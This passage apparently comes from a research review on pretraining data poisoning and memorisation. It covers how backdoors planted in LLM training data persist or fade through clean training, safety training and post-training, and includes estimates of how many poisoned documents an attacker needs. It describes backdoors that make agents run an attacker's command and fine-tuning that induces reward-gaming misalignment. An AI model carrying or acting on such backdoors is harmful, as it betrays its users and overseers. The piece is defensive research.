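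By this measure, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training. For the largest Llama 3 model, the figure is 10%, if Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. The researchers point out that early data can still influence a model indirectly, by changing the course of its later training.

The upper limit can be far too high for a short stage. In the OLMo 2 mid-training run, the peak learning rate was 0.000074 and the weight decay was 0.1. At these settings, weight decay removes less than 9% of even the first update by the end of the stage, but the model lost at least 79% of the initial effect of documents inserted in the first 4,000 steps.

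### Two suites with inserted text throughout

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They inserted most of the experimental data evenly throughout training, so few of their results concern timing. By the end of training, questions seen four times had raised accuracy by about one point, and those seen 144 times had raised it by 19 points. These effects were smaller than those in the earlier study at a similar number of tokens per parameter. The researchers confirmed that the model had forgotten much of the leaked material during the run.

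One of the ten experiments bears on timing. The researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of some training texts, which left a kind of watermark. They then tested whether the model's gradients still carried a trace of that noise. Watermarks added later in training were easier to detect, which the researchers call "recency bias". The learning rate stayed roughly constant for the first 90% of training and then fell to zero, so smaller steps did little to weaken most of the later watermarks.

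*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of English-French models, covers both leaked tests and backdoors. The developers deliberately added benchmark test sets late in training. Late additions alone can't show how the same questions would have affected the models if added earlier.

They also planted two backdoors in the pretraining data, using sequences of three Latin words to make the model switch from English to French or German. Each backdoor had 25,600 poisoned samples, about a hundred times the 250 documents in the attack by Souly and colleagues. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and more than 98% in the models with 8 and 24 billion parameters. Because the samples were spread through the corpus, these results don't show whether backdoors work better when inserted at a particular point in training.

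### How many early exposures match a late one

The table converts the available measurements into a common ratio, on the assumption that the effect grows in proportion to the number of exposures. That assumption is accurate for the log-probabilities Banaei and colleagues measured, but only roughly right for accuracy on test questions.

| Experiment | Effect measured | Early exposures that match one late exposure |
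|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 mid-training, with decay to zero (Banaei and colleagues) | Log-probability of a document | 1 to 1.4 |
| OLMo-7B, 25,000 steps apart (Bordt and colleagues) | Accuracy on leaked questions | About 8 |
| OLMo-1B, about 3,500 steps apart (Bordt and colleagues) | Accuracy on leaked questions | About 25 |

The first ratio includes the effect of the lower learning rate, because the late documents came near the end of a decay. The other two mostly reflect forgetting, because they compare a fresh exposure with an old one over a small part of the run, during which the learning rate probably changed little. If the late documents in the OLMo 2 run had come at the same learning rate as the early ones, each would have had at least about five times the remaining effect of an early one, since at most 21% of the early effect remained.

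In these data, a late exposure has as much effect as several early ones when the learning rate stays high, but the advantage can almost disappear when the rate falls to zero, so no single ratio applies in general. A test with a small network by Gao and colleagues supports the idea that the advantage comes from forgetting. They trained the network on identical examples, with the extra repetitions of certain patterns placed either early or late. When the network's memory faded by 1.2% per step, the final average probability of those patterns was 0.42 with early repetition and 0.72 with late repetition. Without this fading, the difference was 0.02.

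### Remembering a text and learning a behaviour

Whether a model can reproduce a memorised text often depends on how closely the prompt resembles the original. In Hubble, models could complete a person's ID code when given the biography up to that point, but not when given only the name. When Wei and colleagues inserted test questions in one format and tested the models in another, the models did worse on those questions than on ones they had never seen. Banaei and colleagues found that only about 35% (uncertainty range 10% to 53%) of the effect of training on a paper's source code carried over to the text of its PDF.

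Poisoned documents share a trigger and a response but otherwise differ, so copies of a single text don't represent them well. In a closer comparison, Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies of each biography with paraphrases. Among frequently repeated biographies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases recovered personal details from a name alone better than the one trained on exact copies. The runs that varied timing used exact copies, so they don't show whether a link learned from varied texts fades as quickly.

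Facts learned from varied texts can also take a lot of data to maintain. In *Train Once, Answer All*, software adjusted the number of paraphrases of four fictional texts every 1,000 steps so that the model's knowledge of them would follow a rising target. This took 26 million tokens (about 6.5 million per text), and the finished model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The gibberish backdoor needed only about 420,000 tokens. A model evidently learns to produce gibberish after one fixed phrase much more easily than it learns several specific facts.

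A trigger could last longer in a model's memory than a test question because it is rare. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that models memorised strings of rare tokens more easily than strings of random tokens or text written by a model. Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings differently from benchmark questions.

The length of the run may matter less for backdoors too. The Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens remembered texts less well than those trained on 100 billion, even with the same number of copies. This appears to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant, but in their main comparison the models grew along with the training text. Larger models memorise more easily, which may have partly offset the effect of the extra text. Bordt and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they increased model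 size and training text together, the advantage from seeing a question four times rose from 6 percentage points in their smallest model to about 16 in their two largest.

The abrupt onset of backdoors matters most when estimating how many documents an attacker needs. In the OLMo 2 run, the model kept at most 21% of the effect of early documents. At that rate, 250 early poisoned documents would have the effect of about 50 fresh ones, and 100 were too few in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The backdoor could therefore disappear while the documents still measurably affected the model's probabilities. The attacker would need about 1,200 early documents to retain the effect of 250 fresh ones. These estimates assume that a backdoor fades at the same rate as the probability of an ordinary document, which the memorisation experiments did not test.

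## What clean training afterwards does to a backdoor

A poisoned document late in training has an advantage over an early one because less clean training follows it. How much this helps an attacker depends on how fast clean training erases a backdoor. In the experiments so far, ordinary clean data weakened backdoors slowly, while examples that contradicted the planted behaviour removed it within a few hundred steps. In a few cases, clean training made a backdoor stronger.

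### Clean data that ignores the backdoor

Souly and colleagues followed the decay in Pythia, using the backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. After five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000, they trained the model on clean text for the remaining 995 steps of its schedule. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps:

success ≈ a − b × log₁₀(n)

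where n is the number of clean steps, and a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in clean training then removes the same number of percentage points, so steps 100 to 1,000 weaken the backdoor only as much as steps 10 to 100 did. Doubling the length of a clean stage adds little.

If this pattern held for a whole run, an early backdoor could last surprisingly long. Measured by the sum of learning rates, a backdoor planted at step 35,000 would have faced about 460 times as much later training as the late one did, or 2.7 more tenfold increases. The first thousand steps already contain three tenfold increases, so the early backdoor would lose less than twice as many percentage points as the late one. But this extrapolates far from a short measurement at the schedule's lowest learning rates, and the Hubble model that saw texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the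 end.

The rate of decay also depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues started from step 71,000 and varied the density and frequency of poisoned batches until success was close to 100%, then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors faded at different speeds, and one weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because there were only three such cases, the researchers draw no conclusion about which mixes produce the longest-lasting backdoors. A success rate near 100% may not show how far a backdoor is from failing. If so, a developer can't use the initial success rate to predict how long the backdoor will last.

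In Llama fine-tuning, clean data removed the backdoor almost completely. The model was trained first on the poisoned examples and matching refusals, then on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless instructions, the attack success rate was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. That is about 3,100 steps at the stated batch size of 32, although the graph's caption gives 32,000. The harmless instructions contained neither the trigger nor any refusals, so nothing in them contradicted the backdoor. Meta had already trained this model to refuse harmful requests, and the model presumably went back to refusing them as the backdoor faded.

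### Examples that contradict the backdoor

Unlike ordinary clean text, safety training can target the planted behaviour directly. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training for the German backdoor with examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. The German answers represent harmful ones, and the English answers represent safe ones.

They first applied this to two GPT-3.5-turbo models, each fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, of which 90 were poisoned for one model and 180 for the other. About 100 corrective examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, though it never reached zero. For Pythia, they used 2,000 corrective examples in 250 steps, and the success rate fell almost to zero. The result was the same whether or not they first trained the model to follow instructions on 52,000 ordinary examples.

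A few hundred corrective steps thus did more to weaken the Pythia backdoor than a thousand steps of ordinary pretraining did. The corrective examples never included the trigger, so a developer could use this method without knowing the trigger, but would need to know roughly what behaviour to correct. Real safety data covers harmful requests because every developer expects them, but it may contain nothing about an unexpected behaviour such as favouring one company's products.

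Souly and colleagues also caution that the GPT-3.5 backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes relatively few weights.

### Four attacks after post-training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, October 2024) provided the first evidence on how post-training affects pretraining poison. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They placed the poison at random positions, then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

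| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of triggered responses |
| Repeating the user's private prompt | Yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Preferring one product, or a false answer to a factual comparison | No | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |

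The attack that failed was the one whose target behaviour safety training directly opposes, which fits the results with corrective examples. However, the models may never have learned this backdoor properly. When the trigger was present, they often produced incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the models were too weak to combine the trigger with a sensible answer to a harmful request. As with any backdoor of this kind, they could not check whether it had worked before safety training.

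The gibberish attack survived post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is a little more than twice the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document attack, but the gibberish attack used much shorter documents, so there were probably several thousand of them. The result therefore doesn't show that a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive post-training.

Zhang and colleagues contrast the failed attack with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic models and found that the backdoors survived safety training. Those backdoors came from a large amount of poisoned fine-tuning data after pretraining, and they lasted best in the largest models. Either difference could explain why they survived better.

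### A backdoor that appears after clean fine-tuning

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, post-training made a backdoor visible. Their 100 billion tokens of pretraining data included documents meant to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command. In the most successful version, the trigger was text that can occur naturally in a user's request, and poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

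The table shows the average attack success rate across three training runs of each size. In all columns but the last, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Final rate for a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
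| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The 30.2% average for the largest model after pretraining comes from one run at 85% and two below 5%. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, all three runs were above 80%. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model has not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent receives its tasks. Fine-tuning on that format let the model act on what it had already learned from the poison. Models trained without poison never produced the command.

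Survival also depended on the trigger and on how the documents linked it to the command. With the same trigger and the same amount of poison, a second way of writing the documents gave the largest model a final success rate of only 3.2%. Using a rare string as the trigger gave the largest model a rate of 10.5%, so rarity did not make this backdoor more durable. But the researchers tested the rare string inside unrelated tasks, while the natural trigger was part of the request, which may have made it easier for the model to act on.

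These results provide little evidence about the effect of timing. About 500,000 poisoned documents were spread randomly across 122,000 pretraining steps, or roughly four per batch. The model was still training on them in the last batches, when the learning rate had fallen to a hundredth of its peak, so there was no clean stretch of pretraining between the poison and post-training. The experiment also used about 2,000 times as many poisoned documents as the 250-document attack.

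### How much training post-training involves

The later stages also moved the weights fairly little. The next table shows the sum of the learning rates over the clean training in several experiments, calculated from the published settings. The sum for Pythia's corrective training is based on an assumed constant rate.

| Clean training after the poison | Steps | Sum of learning rates | Attack success afterwards |
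|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, rest of pretraining | 995 | 0.012 | Slowly falling |
| Pythia, corrective examples | 250 | 0.0025 | Near zero |
| Llama, harmless instructions | 3,100 | 0.16 | Near zero |
| 4-billion-parameter agent, supervised fine-tuning | 11,200 | 0.22 | 92% |

The sum is a rough measure, especially for Pythia's corrective training, which used LoRA. Still, the amount of clean training clearly does not predict whether a backdoor survives. The training run with the smallest sum in the table removed a backdoor, while the run with the largest left one working. What the model learned from the clean data, and how it had learned the poison, mattered more.

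For the agents, preference training and reinforcement learning add only about 0.005 to the sum, so it is unsurprising that success barely changed in these stages. Their small effect is weak evidence that the backdoor would resist longer training.

A clean mid-training stage would be much harder for a backdoor to survive. The learning rates in the 100-billion-token stage of Olmo 3's smaller model sum to about 4.9. That is more than 20 times the total for the agents' post-training and nearly 12 times the sum at which Xu and colleagues' search model had half forgotten an isolated fact. So a backdoor that survives post-training could still be lost in mid-training, at least if nothing in the data there reinforces it.

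### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also help a model learn a backdoor, according to *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a summary of *Homeopathic Learning*. In that study, adding ordinary number lists made a model answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned Michael. Another experiment in the study concerned misaligned behaviour.

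Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 970 examples. The poisoned examples showed an assistant exploiting the way its work was graded, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. The clean examples were a model's ordinary answers to similar tasks under a normal system prompt. When all the examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the poisoned examples' prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth were poisoned, the rate reached 15.7% under that prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the normal one. These are the highest rates reached during training, averaged over three runs.

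Clean examples of a different kind had less effect. With general instructions in their place, the rate was 9.7%, and with mathematics problems it was 6.0%. The researchers explain this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the planted trait that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. In the researchers' illustration, a is 50 and c is 1,500, so the model links the trait to the task unless clean examples rule that out. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated clean examples leaves it at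 0.03.

Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples in one dataset and did not test pretraining, so their result does not show that a clean last stage would strengthen a backdoor from earlier training. Adding more clean data weakened the effect once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, and in pretraining attacks with a few hundred poisoned documents, nearly all batches contain none. The result matters more for checking data, because a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone could see almost no effect, then create a backdoor by adding the dataset to a larger mix.

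Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour earns a higher reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to plant a tendency to consult an attacker's outside service. Clean reinforcement learning then raised use of the service from at most 0.2% to 40–98% on prompts like those in training, and to 13–30% on other prompts. A more weakly planted version of the tendency did not grow.

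### Keeping the last stage for trusted data

A developer could reserve mid-training for sources with a known history and use anonymous web text only in earlier stages. An attacker who relies on web pages could not then add documents during mid-training, and any poison from pretraining would have to survive the whole clean stage.

If backdoors fade as fast as ordinary documents did in the OLMo 2 mid-training run, an attacker would need about 1,200 early documents to match 250 fresh ones, and would have to tamper with about 920,000 web pages instead of 190,000. With a clean stage afterwards, a simple attack would thus require tampering with several times as many pages, but it would still be possible.

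The learning rate has to be high enough for the clean data to change the model. The brief, low-rate anneal of the largest Llama 3 model could have erased almost nothing. A higher rate removes more of the earlier poison, but it also makes any poison in the late data more effective. Clean training as a defence therefore depends on how well developers check the late data.

It would also miss backdoors that survive training on clean data. The Llama result suggests that harmless data can wear a backdoor away without contradicting it, but the agents kept theirs through about 1.4 times as much training, by the table's measure. Developers should therefore add examples of the behaviour they want in situations an attacker might exploit. For an agent, these could show it declining to run unfamiliar commands from outside sources. Developers can write such examples without knowing the trigger, although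 Hu and colleagues did not test them against their backdoor.

The clean stage takes little extra work if the developer already curates a mid-training mix, so it is worth including. I would not rely on it to protect an agent with access to important systems. Hu and colleagues likewise argue that developers cannot guarantee clean data, and recommend limiting what an agent can do, checking its commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures work regardless of when the poison entered training.

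### Why tests of the base model can mislead

A developer who tests this defence by measuring a backdoor in the base model before and after the clean stage could get a wrong result in either direction. In two of the three largest models trained by Hu and colleagues, a test straight after pretraining would have found a success rate below 5%, even with the correct trigger and 32 attempts per prompt, but the finished agents ran the attacker's command on most prompts. Conversely, the German backdoor in Pythia worked reliably in the base model but almost disappeared after 250 corrective steps.

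Ordinary capability tests do not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones at every stage. The developer has to test for the backdoor directly after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning.

A tester learns more from trying many different prompts than from repeating a few, because the backdoor evidently works repeatedly on some prompts and hardly ever on the rest. With the rare trigger, the largest agent produced the attacker's command in 1.8% of single attempts. If every prompt had carried that same risk, 32 attempts would have produced the command at least once on about 44% of prompts, but the measured figure was 10.5%.

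Developers do not know an attacker's trigger, but they can plant harmless backdoors of their own. Zhang and colleagues propose adding such test backdoors to large pretraining runs at several poisoning rates and checking which still work in the finished model. Developers could also give each one a different trigger and insert some just before the clean stage and others long before it. This would show how much the stage removes in a real run, at little extra cost. The planted behaviours should vary too, since a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish can survive training that removes one that makes it comply with harmful requests.
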